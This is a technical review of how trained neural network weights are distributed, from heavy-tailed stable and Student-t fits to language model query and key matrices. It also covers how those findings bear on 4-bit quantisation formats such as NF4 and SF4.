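Sums of many independent draws with finite variance tend towards a Gaussian. If the draws have sufficiently heavy power-law tails, suitably scaled sums tend towards a non-Gaussian stable distribution instead, a result that *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) uses. A trained weight is a starting value plus a long sum of updates, so a stable distribution is a natural candidate for its distribution if the updates are heavy-tailed and close to independent.

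Three studies fitted the family to pretrained networks:

- *Exploring Weight Distributions and Dependence in Neural Networks With α-Stable Distributions*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, found that over 80% of layers departed from a Gaussian and had heavy tails. Between 10% and 35% were asymmetric.
- Qu and colleagues fitted 699 matrices from ten networks in PyTorch's library one by one. The fitted $\alpha$ was below 1.95 in 99.7% of them.
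- *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020) fitted convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. In the first three layers of one of them, VGG-16, $\alpha$ was about 1.7.

These results are good evidence that most of the layers are not exactly Gaussian, but poor evidence of infinite variance, because no stable distribution has both finite variance and tails heavier than a Gaussian's. A Student-t density falls off as $|w|^{-(1+\nu)}$, so a stable distribution with $\alpha = 1.7$ has a tail as heavy as a Student-t with $\nu = 1.7$. Since $\alpha$ cannot exceed 2, the tails of a stable distribution are either Gaussian or heavier than those of a Student-t with $\nu = 2$. If the weights follow a Student-t with $\nu = 5$, no stable distribution has the right tail.

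The fitting procedure will still return a value of $\alpha$, determined mostly by the body of the distribution, where nearly all the weights are. A common quick estimate of $\alpha$ uses only the ratio of the range of the central 90% of values to the range of the middle half. By that estimate, Student-t weights with $\nu = 5$ get an $\alpha$ of about 1.7, the same as VGG-16's early layers. Laplace weights get about 1.45, even though their tails are exponential and all their moments are finite. The published studies that describe their fits used maximum likelihood, which is more sensitive to the tails, so their values may differ somewhat from these, but the body shifts that fit in the same direction.

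The difference between a Student-t and a stable distribution matters a lot when looking for unusual connections. VGG-16's third layer has 73,728 weights. If a Student-t with $\nu = 5$ and a stable distribution with $\alpha = 1.7$ are scaled so that the middle half of the weights covers the same range, the stable distribution would put about 50 weights beyond 20 of the Student-t's standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the Student-t. A weight at $20\sigma$ is therefore ordinary if the null model is the stable distribution, but a striking outlier if it is the Student-t.

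The checks accompanying these fits don't resolve the matter. The VGG-16 study converted each weight into its rank under the fitted distribution and plotted a histogram of the ranks, which would be flat for a perfect fit. The histogram was flatter for the stable fit than for the Gaussian one, especially at the ends. But if each bar covers 2% of the ranks, the end bars combine moderately large weights with any extreme ones, so they can't show how far out the extreme ones lie. The study also pooled each layer's biases with its weights. In the first layer, this adds 64 biases to 1,728 weights, enough to thicken the tail if the biases are larger.

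Qu and colleagues compared the stable fit only with a Gaussian, which is also a stable distribution. A maximum-likelihood stable fit therefore can't have a lower likelihood than a Gaussian one, whatever the true distribution is. Their Shapiro–Wilk tests rejected a Gaussian in 99.6% of matrices, which is weak evidence at these sample sizes. They acknowledged that the stable fit was imperfect, attributed this to the finite size of the matrices, and noted that their theory requires only a power-law tail. A comparison with a Student-t or a Laplace would have tested whether the tails follow a power law at all.

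*Arbitrage equilibrium and the emergence of universal microstructure in deep neural networks* (2024) fitted lognormal distributions, which are strongly skewed and have heavy tails, to seven networks, including the image models VGGNet-16, Xception and BlazePose. In these fits, each weight counted in proportion to its size. In networks with more than 100 million connections, the lognormal's width parameter was nearly constant at about 0.65, which the paper presents as a universal structure that emerges in training.

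Gaussian weights would give almost the same number. Counting them in proportion to their size gives a density proportional to $x\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is the Rayleigh distribution. The logarithm of a Rayleigh variable has a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt{24} \approx 0.64$ for any $\sigma$, and a maximum-likelihood lognormal fit returns exactly that value. So the constant 0.65 may well indicate that the weight distributions of large networks are roughly Gaussian in the body, but it isn't evidence of lognormal tails.

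### Which layers and architectures depart most

ResNet20's pattern of heavy tails in layers near the image and Gaussian weights in later layers does not hold everywhere. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) fitted several families of distributions to the magnitudes of trained weights and found that truncated normal and truncated Pareto distributions (the latter a power law with an upper limit) fit best. The Pareto did better in later layers and in deeper networks, which looks like the opposite trend. The two results may be compatible, since a Pareto density is highest at the smallest values. A layer with many near-zero weights would therefore favour it even if the layer's largest weights were not unusually large, while Fortuin and colleagues' $\nu$ responds to variation in overall strength.

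*Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018) reports a third pattern in a network with three successive sets of connections, examined before and after learning. The first and third sets became skewed, with more negative weights. The middle set stayed close to normal, but its variance grew and it developed long tails. When the same kind of network learned from natural images, the distribution became markedly skewed even though its mean stayed near zero, so the skew is not just a shift of the whole distribution towards negative weights. These studies give no reliable rule for how the distribution varies with depth. The first layer of an image network is a sensible place to look for heavy tails, but the other layers need measuring too.

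Recent, much larger image models depart from a Gaussian more mildly. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* includes SAM-h, a vision transformer that outlines objects in images, SigLIP, which matches images with captions, and ConvNeXt-xlarge, a convolutional network. For each matrix, the study discarded weights beyond $3\sigma$ and computed the kurtosis of the rest, then averaged over the model. It compared the results with 3, but a Gaussian cut off at $3\sigma$ has a kurtosis of only 2.83, so the right comparison is with the last row here:

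| Model | Share beyond $3\sigma$ | Kurtosis of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-xlarge | 0.82% | 3.33 |
| SAM-h | 0.74% | 3.26 |
| SigLIP | 0.61% | 3.12 |
| Gaussian | 0.27% | 2.83 |

All three models have between two and three times the Gaussian share of weights beyond $3\sigma$. A Student-t with $\nu = 10$ would have 0.73%, almost the same as SAM-h, and a Laplace would have 1.4%. On average, these models are near the point where Dotzel and colleagues, in their survey of thirty networks, start to count a distribution as normal. At least out to $3\sigma$, their tails are much lighter than the infinite-variance tails of the stable fits. The trimming removes the weights needed to check the tails further out.

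The average skewness in all three was 0.00, while the 2024 stable-fit study classified up to 35% of layers as asymmetric. These findings need not conflict, because a statistical test on a large layer can detect an asymmetry too small to appear in the second decimal place, and discarding the tails would also hide any asymmetry in them.

The convolutional ConvNeXt has slightly heavier tails than the two transformer-based models, but the gap is small compared with the variation within each model, where the standard deviation of kurtosis across layers and modules is about 0.4. The difference between these models and the MNIST networks is larger, but it can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the small networks also differed in data, size and training. Fortuin and colleagues trained them for hundreds of epochs on a small dataset, with no penalty on large weights.

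## Trained language models

The feed-forward matrices of trained language models have weight distributions that are nearly Gaussian in the body, with somewhat heavier tails. The query and key projections, the two matrices in an attention layer that determine which tokens attend to which, are further from Gaussian, and in some models they aren't roughly Gaussian at all. Early studies missed this difference because they relied on histograms, and some later studies hid it by averaging over whole models.

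### Conjecture on GPT-2 and Pythia

In a 2023 survey of GPT-2, Conjecture reported that the weights were nearly Gaussian and, unlike the activations, tended to have no outliers. Conjecture wrote that all the weight matrices in the GPT-2 family followed the same pattern, but the post's only histogram of connection weights was of the input feed-forward matrix in block 5 of GPT2-medium.

The exception was LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In block 5 the gains clustered around 0.45, with scattered outliers, mostly towards zero. A Gaussian zero model isn't a natural description of gains and biases, because they aren't connections between units and they normally start at fixed values (one for gains, zero for biases) instead of random ones.

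GPT-2 has no public checkpoints from the middle of training, but Pythia does. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* followed five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, through 142 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. In the new post, Conjecture accepted a commenter's point that the GPT-2 weights had sharper peaks and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The heading for the Pythia results announced "a rapid phase transition from Gaussian to extreme heavy tails", but this did not happen in every matrix:

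- The feed-forward matrices moved from a Gaussian towards a logistic distribution within the first few thousand of 143,000 steps, and had settled by step 20,000.
- Pythia stores the query, key and value projections as one fused matrix. This matrix made a similar change suddenly, at about step 20,000, and developed the strongest outliers.
- The attention output matrix stayed mostly Gaussian throughout.

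The logistic distribution is a bell curve with exponential tails and an excess kurtosis of 1.2. It would put about 3,900 of 16.8 million weights beyond $5\sigma$, compared with ten for a Gaussian. Conjecture did not claim that the logistic fitted well, and a power law did not fit well either. Conjecture's closest description was a mostly Gaussian bulk with tails heavier than those of a Gaussian or a logistic. In an addendum, Conjecture compared models trained with and without duplicate documents and found nearly the same patterns, so the heavy tails are not specific to one training run.

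All of this evidence consists of plots, so "extreme" is not quantified. Ding's later fits to the same model family allow a partial check. Logistic weights would have a Weibull shape $k$ of about 1.16, compared with 1.205 for Gaussian ones. At the end of training, Ding's medians for Pythia's feed-forward and attention output matrices were between 1.184 and 1.203, nearer the Gaussian value. The fused matrices had medians from 1.05 to 1.18, so "logistic" is a fair description of some of them. In the feed-forward matrices, the change Conjecture saw was probably in the tails, which Ding's fit leaves out.

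### Averages over large models

The strongest claim for Gaussian weights comes from Si, Jiang and Shen in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*. Besides the three image models already described, they examined six others, each either a language model or a vision-language model built on one. As before, the kurtosis excludes weights beyond $3\sigma$. The ± values are standard deviations across layers and modules.

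| Model | Share beyond $3\sigma$ | Kurtosis of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.49% | 3.02 ± 0.24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51% | 3.06 ± 0.44 |
| Ovis1.6 | 0.60% | 3.10 ± 0.22 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.61% | 3.12 ± 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.64% | 3.27 ± 1.32 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.27% | 2.83 ± 0.00 |
| Gaussian | 0.27% | 2.83 |

Five of the six models have roughly twice the Gaussian share of weights beyond $3\sigma$. A Student-t with $\nu = 20$ would give LLaMA-7B's share, and one with $\nu = 12$ would give Qwen2.5-32B's. Both depart only mildly from a Gaussian and would count as normal under the cutoff of $\nu = 10$ that Dotzel and colleagues suggest. The large spread for Qwen2.5-32B shows that some of its matrices are very different from its average.

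LLaVA-NeXT's weights match a Gaussian to two decimal places in every layer and module, which is hard to believe of a trained model. Idefics3 is also built on Llama 3, but its weights do not match a Gaussian this closely. The LLaVA-NeXT analysis may have used freshly initialised weights instead of trained ones, which can happen when software fails to match a checkpoint to the model's code. Unless someone reproduces the result, it is poor evidence about trained weights.

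Si, Jiang and Shen also noticed matrices with unusually sharp peaks, mostly in the early layers. They attribute the sharpness to a surplus of tiny values and argue that the remaining weights are Gaussian. Their clearest example is a layer of the image model ConvNeXt in which about 35% of the weights are smaller than 0.001. Deleting those weights lowered the kurtosis of the layer's two matrices from 4.34 and 4.50 to 2.85 and 2.97.

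This result is close to an arithmetic necessity. Weights very near zero add almost nothing to $E[w^2]$ or $E[w^4]$ except by increasing the count. Deleting a share $p$ of them divides both averages by $1-p$, so

$$\frac{E[w^4]/(1-p)}{\left(E[w^2]/(1-p)\right)^2} = (1-p)\,\frac{E[w^4]}{E[w^2]^2}.$$

With $p = 0.35$, the two values become 2.82 and 2.93, almost exactly what the study reports. The same drop would occur whatever the shape of the remaining weights' distribution, so it doesn't show that they are Gaussian.

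### Whether the Gaussian part is noise

From these shapes Si, Jiang and Shen build an account of what the weights contain. They suppose that there is an ideal weight matrix $W^*$, mostly zeros, whose few non-zero values are partly Gaussian and partly outliers. Training on $n$ examples then recovers it with random error:

$$W \approx W^* + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2/n).$$

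If the noise is wide, it hides the signal and the histogram looks Gaussian, but if it is narrow, the many zeros of $W^*$ produce a sharp peak. On this view, the bell curve in most matrices is the distribution of the noise, and the sharply peaked matrices in early layers are the ones that training has fitted best.

The support for this account comes from a simulation in which Si, Jiang and Shen made ten million synthetic weights, up to two million of them non-zero. Nearly all the non-zero values came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at both very small and large magnitudes, and 0.5% were outliers between 0.6 and 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.005 gave a histogram that looked like a single vertical line. Noise of 0.01 gave an inverted T, 0.03 to 0.05 gave a sharp peak, and 0.1 or more gave roughly a bell curve. The researchers had seen each of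 these shapes in real models.

The simulation shows that signal plus noise can produce the observed shapes, but other processes can produce them too. Apart from the outliers and the cutoffs, the synthetic weights are a mixture of two zero-mean Gaussians, a narrow one for positions with only noise and a wider one for positions with signal and noise. Any matrix with two such Gaussian populations would give the same histogram, even if every weight were learned. In a related case, Ding traced much of the surplus of small weights in the early feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-7B to whole channels of small weights, a pattern that randomly scattered signal would not produce.

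The theoretical argument for Gaussian noise also concerns the distribution of one weight across many training runs, whereas a histogram shows many weights from one run. The argument relies on a result about M-estimators, which are values chosen to minimise an average error over a sample. Under suitable conditions, estimates from repeated fresh samples vary around their target in an approximately Gaussian way. The two distributions coincide only if the noise is independent and equally wide for every weight, which the formula assumes. The standard conditions also include a single best solution, but a neural network has many equivalent ones because the numbering of its hidden units is arbitrary.

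Si, Jiang and Shen ran a more direct test on DeBERTaV3-base, a language model for classification tasks. They replaced its weights with Gaussian noise and trained only the standard deviations. The average score on GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, was 45.1, compared with 88.2 for ordinary fine-tuning of the pretrained model. On a task with three possible answers, accuracy was 35%, barely above guessing. A Gaussian histogram with a tuned spread is not enough for good performance, which also depends on the value of each individual weight. This result led Si, Jiang and Shen to add the sparse signal to their account.

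A second experiment kept DeBERTa's pretrained weights and added a fixed matrix of Gaussian noise to each weight matrix, training only 72 scaling factors for the noise. The average score was 78.6, compared with 71.7 from training only the output layer. The paper concluded that the changes made by fine-tuning "can be directly derived from Gaussian noise". A simpler explanation is that the directions were random but training set how far the weights moved along each one, so the learned information lay in the 72 factors. Scoring the same noise with untrained factors of similar size would help distinguish the two explanations.

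Their measurements support a claim about the shape of the weight distribution, but not about what the weights encode. When they kept only the weights beyond $2\sigma$ or $3\sigma$ in a LLaVA model, the model failed, which counts against treating everything in the bell as noise.

### Feed-forward matrices in twelve models

Ding's 2026 study avoids averaging by fitting every matrix separately. It covers twelve models from seven families: Pythia (five sizes), OLMo-1, OLMo-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 (two sizes) and Qwen3. The models have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and were trained on 300 billion to about 36 trillion tokens where the developers published a figure. All are base models, which have not been tuned for chat.

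| Matrices | Models | Median $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian reference | none | 1.205 |
| Feed-forward | All twelve | 1.186 to 1.204 |
| Query and key, heads share keys | LLaMA-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| Query, key and value fused | Pythia | 1.05 to 1.18 |
| Query and key, separate keys for every head | OLMo-1, OLMo-2 | 0.76 to 0.99 |

The feed-forward medians are very similar, with a standard deviation of 0.51% of their mean. Leaving out any one family gives a figure between 0.47% and 0.57%, so no single family is responsible for the agreement. The models differ in their nonlinear functions, where they normalise activations and how their developers initialised them. Their typical weight size also varies widely. Averaged over the feed-forward and attention output matrices, the fitted Weibull scale is 0.0026 in Mistral-7B and 0.0225 in Qwen3-8B, but the shape is almost the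 same.

All twelve medians are slightly below the Gaussian reference. A Student-t distribution has a $k$ of 1.195 when $\nu$ is about 25, and 1.186 when $\nu$ is about 13. Si, Jiang and Shen's average shares of weights beyond $3\sigma$ correspond to similar values of $\nu$, although their values come from the tails and Ding's come from the body of the distribution. If a Student-t with $\nu = 25$ also described the far tails, a matrix of 16.8 million weights would have about 360 values beyond $5\sigma$, compared with about ten under a Gaussian. Ding's fit can't confirm this. Ding examined the tails in eight models and also found isolated extreme weights in all of them.

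Besides measuring the small distances from a Gaussian described above, *WaterSIC* compared Gaussian and Laplace fits to the weights of Llama-2-7B. The Gaussian fitted better in at least 30 of the 32 layers for each type of feed-forward matrix and for the attention value and output matrices. This independent result agrees with Ding, since Laplace weights would have a $k$ of 1.

Individual matrices can still differ markedly from the median for the whole model. In three of the Qwen models, some early feed-forward matrices had a much lower $k$ because of the suppressed channels. The attention value and output matrices usually have a $k$ close to that of the feed-forward matrices, but in the middle layers of OLMo-1, the output matrices had a median $k$ of about 1.04, well below the logistic value.

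Given these results, a Gaussian is a reasonable first description of the bulk of the weights in most feed-forward matrices for someone interpreting the connections. Ding found that in Pythia these weights had moved far from their starting values, so a Gaussian shape doesn't show that weights stayed near where they started.

### Query and key matrices

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses a query projection to turn a token's vector into a query, and a key projection to turn other tokens' vectors into keys. The better a query matches a key, the more the head attends to that token. Every head has its own key projection in multi-head attention, but grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one. In LLaMA-3 and Mistral, four query heads share each key projection.

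Ding found the largest departures in OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, which give every head its own keys. In most models, the key matrices departed further than the query matrices; LLaMA-3 was the exception. In OLMo-1, blocks with a query or key $k$ below 1 were concentrated between blocks 7 and 28 of 32. The lowest value in OLMo-2 was 0.25, for the key matrix of block 2, but a Weibull curve fitted that matrix badly, so the value suggests that the matrix is unusual but is not a reliable estimate of $k$.

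The data cannot separate the effect of key sharing from the effects of model family and training recipe. The group with the lowest values contains only two models, both from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family. The models that share keys come from other developers and differ in data, width, depth and normalisation placement.

Pythia also gives every head its own keys, and its departures from Gaussian are smaller than OLMo's. But a third of each fused matrix is value weights, which may hide a larger departure in the query and key weights. Llama-2-7B, whose query and key matrices were the least Gaussian in *WaterSIC*, has separate keys as well. The Llama result supports the contrast between matrix types in another model family but doesn't settle whether sharing keys reduces the departure. Ding proposes testing this by training otherwise identical models with and without shared keys.

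### What a low $k$ looks like in the weights

A lower $k$ means that the sizes of the weights cover a wider range relative to one another. Under a Weibull curve, the ratio between the size at the 90th percentile and the size at the 10th is

$$\left(\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1/0.9)}\right)^{1/k} \approx 21.9^{1/k}.$$

| $k$ | Ratio of 90th to 10th percentile | Comparable body |
|---|---|---|
| 1.205 | 13 | Gaussian |
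| 1.16 | 14 | Logistic, or Student-t with $\nu \approx 6$ |
| 1.10 | 17 | Student-t with $\nu \approx 3$ |
| 1.00 | 22 | Laplace |
| 0.76 | 58 | Sharper than Laplace |

The query and key matrices of the models with shared keys would thus still look bell-shaped on a histogram. At the bottom of OLMo's range, the histogram would have a tall spike at zero and broad sides. For a Weibull with $k = 0.8$, the 99th percentile of weight size is about 11 times the median, compared with less than four times for a Gaussian.

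Heavy tails only partly explain a low $k$, because many query and key weights in OLMo-1 and OLMo-2 are also almost zero. In Ding's prediction test, the Weibull's median error at the 99th percentile was a factor of about 1.3 for OLMo-2's query and key matrices. At the 1st percentile, the Weibull, gamma and lognormal all missed by factors of roughly 60 to 200, because far more weights were near zero than any of these distributions predicted. In OLMo-1, the small weights had magnitudes down to about 0.00001.

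Differences between heads could produce part of this pattern, because a histogram of the whole matrix mixes the heads together. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog survey of fourteen models including GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA 3.1 and Mistral, examined each head separately. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, heads initialized from the same Gaussian ended up with visibly different spreads. Within a head, the query and key weights usually stayed roughly Gaussian, although some heads had heavier tails.

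Pooling heads that differ in spread by a factor of two could lower $k$ to about 1.15, as it did in Pythia-70m, which would put $k$ within the range for models with shared keys. For $k$ to fall to 0.8, the heads' spreads would typically have to be about three times larger or smaller than average. Fitting OLMo's heads one at a time would show whether pooling accounts for its low values, but the blog survey didn't include OLMo.

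The survey also measured entropy, which for a given variance is highest for a Gaussian. The entropy of the query weights was only slightly below the Gaussian value in nearly all heads, so their distributions were close to Gaussian. The post describes the small shortfall as "sub-Gaussian", but both heavy and light tails reduce entropy at fixed variance, so entropy shows how far a distribution is from Gaussian but not whether its tails are heavier or lighter.

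A head with nearly Gaussian query and key weights can still have a heavy-tailed effect on attention. Its score for two tokens with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$x_i^{\mathsf T} W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K\, x_j,$$

so the product $W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K$ determines which pairs of tokens score highly. In *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, this product had much heavier tails than either matrix alone, in every family. The post attributes this to multiplication amplifying small departures from a Gaussian. With independent weights, that effect would be weak. In the smallest GPT-2, each entry of the product is a sum of 64 terms. If the weights were independent with a kurtosis of 4 instead of 3, each term would have an excess kurtosis of 4 × 4 − 3 = 13, but the sum would have only 13/64, or about 0.2. Strongly heavy tails in the product therefore suggest that the weights depend on one another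 or that their spread varies across the matrix. For interpreting attention, the histogram of the product may be more useful than those of the two matrices.

### Untested explanations for the query and key drift

Ding lists five possible causes of the low values in query and key matrices, and tests none of them:

- **Selective attention.** To attend to some tokens and ignore others, a head may need to amplify some directions of its input and suppress the rest, which could make weight sizes more unequal.
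- **The optimiser.** AdamW, the standard training algorithm, scales the step for each weight separately. Its updates can resemble steps of equal size in the direction of each gradient's sign, which might push some weights away from zero.
- **Extreme attention scores.** Some heads learn to do nothing by producing very large scores for tokens that carry little information. The gradients associated with those scores might stretch the key matrix.
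- **The residual stream.** Query and key matrices read from the running total that all blocks write to, so changes elsewhere might affect them.
- **The length of training.** The drift might grow with the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate and by the weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero.

Only the last has any direct support, and it is weak. Across the five Pythia models, the fused matrix's median $k$ fell from 1.18 to 1.05 as this product rose from 0.17 to 1.43. However, the 410-million and one-billion-parameter models have the same product but differ by 0.03 in $k$. Model size, width, depth and learning rate also changed across the five models, so any of them could be responsible for the fall in $k$.

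Key sharing may also matter, because a key projection that serves several query heads may be less able to specialise for any one of them. That would fit the milder departures in LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen, but it doesn't predict how large the difference should be.

### Mixture-of-experts models and Muon

Ding's twelve models are all dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights in each layer. The GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models in the other surveys are also dense, as are the SmolLM2, Qwen2 and LLaMA 3 models in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025). Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many separate feed-forward networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some experts may be trained on far more data than others and end up with a wider spread of weights. A survey would then need to fit each expert separately, because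 pooling weights with different spreads can make the tail look heavier than it is in any single expert.

Many newer models were also trained with a different optimiser. AdamW was the default for nearly a decade, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 to these models. According to the same paper, Adam, on which AdamW is based, adjusts the step size for each weight, while Muon adjusts the whole update matrix so that its singular values are nearly equal.

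Equal singular values don't determine the shape of a matrix's weight histogram. The singular values of a large random rotation matrix and of the identity matrix are all exactly one, but the rotation matrix has nearly Gaussian entries, while the identity matrix has only zeros and ones. Results from models trained with AdamW may therefore not carry over to models trained with Muon, or vice versa.

The available experiments on Muon do not settle the question. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-style models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. It found that under Muon without weight decay, the largest singular values grew steadily, mainly because the matrix rows grew in size. Uneven growth across rows would give the whole matrix heavy tails, but the result is about the size of the weights, not their distribution.

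*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that the kurtosis of the weights after training with Muon and with Adam differed by less than 0.0001 on all eight tasks. However, both optimisers were only used to fine-tune an existing model with LoRA, which adds a small low-rank correction to each pretrained matrix. Such a correction barely changes the weight histogram whichever optimiser produces it, so this result is not evidence of what Muon does over a full pretraining run.

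## What 4-bit number formats show about the normal fit

Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Storing weights in 4 bits cuts the memory to roughly a quarter, but the software then has to round every weight to one of only sixteen levels. Levels far from zero are wasted if few weights lie there, but crowding the levels near zero means large weights are rounded badly. Engineers who fix the levels in advance therefore have to assume something about how the weights are distributed, and the accuracy of the compressed model gives some evidence of whether that assumption is right.

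### Building NF4 from Gaussian quantiles

NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat, is a bet on the Gaussian. It comes from *QLoRA* by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), a paper on fine-tuning large models with little memory. According to Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, the released code builds the levels like this:

1. Set aside a probability of $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{32}+\tfrac{1}{30}\right) \approx 0.032$ at each end of a standard Gaussian.
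2. Take eight evenly spaced probabilities from $\delta$ to 1/2, and nine from 1/2 to $1-\delta$. Both sets contain 1/2, so there are sixteen different probabilities.
3. Find the Gaussian quantile for each one, meaning the value that a Gaussian draw falls below with that probability. The quantiles run from −1.848 to 1.848, and the one for 1/2 is zero.
4. Divide all of them by 1.848.

The resulting levels are −1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723 and 1. Neighbouring levels are about 0.08 apart near zero and up to 0.30 apart at the ends. The positive side has one more level than the negative side because the designers wanted an exact zero.

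To compress a matrix, the software splits it into blocks of 64 weights and stores the largest absolute value in each block, $M$. It then divides every weight in the block by $M$ and records the nearest level. For example, if $M$ is 0.05, a weight of 0.012 becomes 0.24, which rounds to the level 0.246. Multiplying that level by $M$ restores the weight as 0.0123.

Dettmers and colleagues called NF4 information-theoretically optimal for Gaussian weights because such weights would use all sixteen levels equally often. In their tests, it clearly beat 4-bit integers and an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format. *Towards Green AI* (2026) still recommends it over the floating-point option in bitsandbytes, a popular compression library.

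### The normality test in QLoRA

Dettmers and colleagues supported the Gaussian assumption with a Shapiro–Wilk test on LLaMA-7B. They had noticed that different units had different normal distributions, so they tested each unit's weights separately. At the 5% level, the test rejected normality for 7.5% of units, only 2.5 percentage points more than it would for perfectly Gaussian weights.

Each unit in this model has at least 4,096 weights, which is enough for the test to detect even moderately heavy tails. In a sample of that size, the excess kurtosis of a Student-t with $\nu = 20$ would be almost five standard errors from zero, so the test should have rejected normality for most units if their tails were that heavy. Yet Si, Jiang and Shen's count of weights beyond $3\sigma$ in whole matrices of the same model implies $\nu = 20$.

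Both results can be right if the weights of each unit are nearly Gaussian but the spread differs between units. By the mixture formula for kurtosis, $\sigma$ would have to vary by only about 18% from unit to unit. In that case, much of the heavy tail in a LLaMA-7B matrix would come from units whose weights are all somewhat large, rather than from unusual single connections. Dettmers and colleagues note that the test's p-values may be inaccurate for samples this large, which could lead to too few rejections as well as too many.

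### Why NF4 is not optimal for Gaussian weights

Dividing by the largest weight in a block changes the distribution, as Yoshida pointed out. Suppose a block holds $B$ independent standard Gaussian weights $Z_1, \dots, Z_B$. The software rounds

$$X_i = \frac{Z_i}{\max_j |Z_j|}.$$

One weight per block is exactly −1 or 1. The others roughly follow a Gaussian cut off at ±1, and its width depends on the block size. In a block of 64, the largest weight is typically about $2.55\sigma$, so the standard deviation before the cut is 1/2.55, or 0.39. In a block of 4,096, the largest is typically $3.76\sigma$, so the standard deviation is 0.27. But the NF4 levels are quantiles of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/1.848, or 0.54, whatever the block size.

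The outer levels therefore receive too few weights. In blocks of 4,096, fewer than 1% of Gaussian weights would typically round to the top two levels, compared with 12.5% if all 16 levels were used equally. When Yoshida compressed LLaMA-13B in blocks of 64, each level's share of the weights ranged from 2% to 9%, instead of being 6.25%.

Equal use of the levels turned out to be a poor goal, since the levels Yoshida constructed to have this property compressed real models quite badly. He then built AF4, which minimises the average absolute rounding error of the scaled weights while keeping levels at −1, 0 and 1. He compared AF4 with NF4 by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. AF4 did better in eight of ten comparisons with blocks of 4,096 weights, but in only six of ten with the usual blocks of 64. His objection refutes the claim that NF4 is optimal, but, as he stresses,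 it doesn't cast doubt on NF4's measured accuracy.

### Student Float and the fits to thirty networks

Dotzel and colleagues used the same quantile method but replaced the Gaussian with a Student-t. To choose $\nu$, they fitted a Student-t to the weights of each layer in thirty networks and averaged $\nu$ across the layers of each network. The average was below 10 in 25 networks. It was 6.78 for LLaMA2-7B, 2.04 for GPT-2 and 1.66 for Mistral-7B, and the highest was 13.5, for FLAN-T5. In OPT-125M, a small language model, $\nu$ averaged 13.8 for the value matrices, just under 10 for the query and key matrices, and 5.7 for the second feed-forward matrix.

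The SF4 (Student Float) format uses $\nu = 5$. On LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy across several tasks was 0.76% higher than NF4's. On LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, it beat NF4 in six of seven models when neither format had extra calibration. Some of these gains are within the noise, since OPT-1B scored 58.02% with SF4 and 57.89% uncompressed, and rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model.

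The gain also depended on the block size. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, SF4 lost 1.2 percentage points less accuracy than NF4 when a whole channel shared one scale, and 0.5 points less in blocks of 128 weights. In blocks of 32, NF4 was slightly ahead. Heavy tails would explain this pattern, because an extreme weight in a smaller block distorts the scale for fewer other weights.

### Formats from 2025 and 2026

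Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, start from a classical result about where levels should go. Cut the distribution into narrow sections of width $w$, and let section $i$ contain a share $p_i$ of the weights and $n_i$ evenly spaced levels. Its contribution to the mean squared rounding error is

$$\frac{p_i w^2}{12\,n_i^2}.$$

For a fixed number of levels, the total squared error is smallest when $n_i \propto p_i^{1/3}$. The levels should be denser where weights are common, but less so than if each level were used equally often. For Gaussian weights, the best levels follow a Gaussian $\sqrt{3}$ times as wide. For Student-t weights, they follow another Student-t with $\nu' = (\nu - 2)/3$ degrees of freedom, which is a Cauchy distribution when $\nu = 5$. SF4 spaces its levels for equal use, so they don't minimise the squared error even when the weights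 follow a Student-t exactly.

Orr and colleagues tested formats on eleven models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Phi 4 families. Their Laplace and Student-t formats generally did best with 4-bit levels and block scaling. Their Gaussian format and NF4 performed about equally, and SF4 did worse, which contradicts Dotzel and colleagues' finding that SF4 beats NF4. Orr and colleagues suggest that the precision of the stored block scale may explain the disagreement. If such a detail can reverse the ranking, the earlier result is weak evidence about the value of $\nu$. Orr and colleagues' histograms are more direct evidence, and show heavy tails that look closest to a Student-t, with some variation between matrices.

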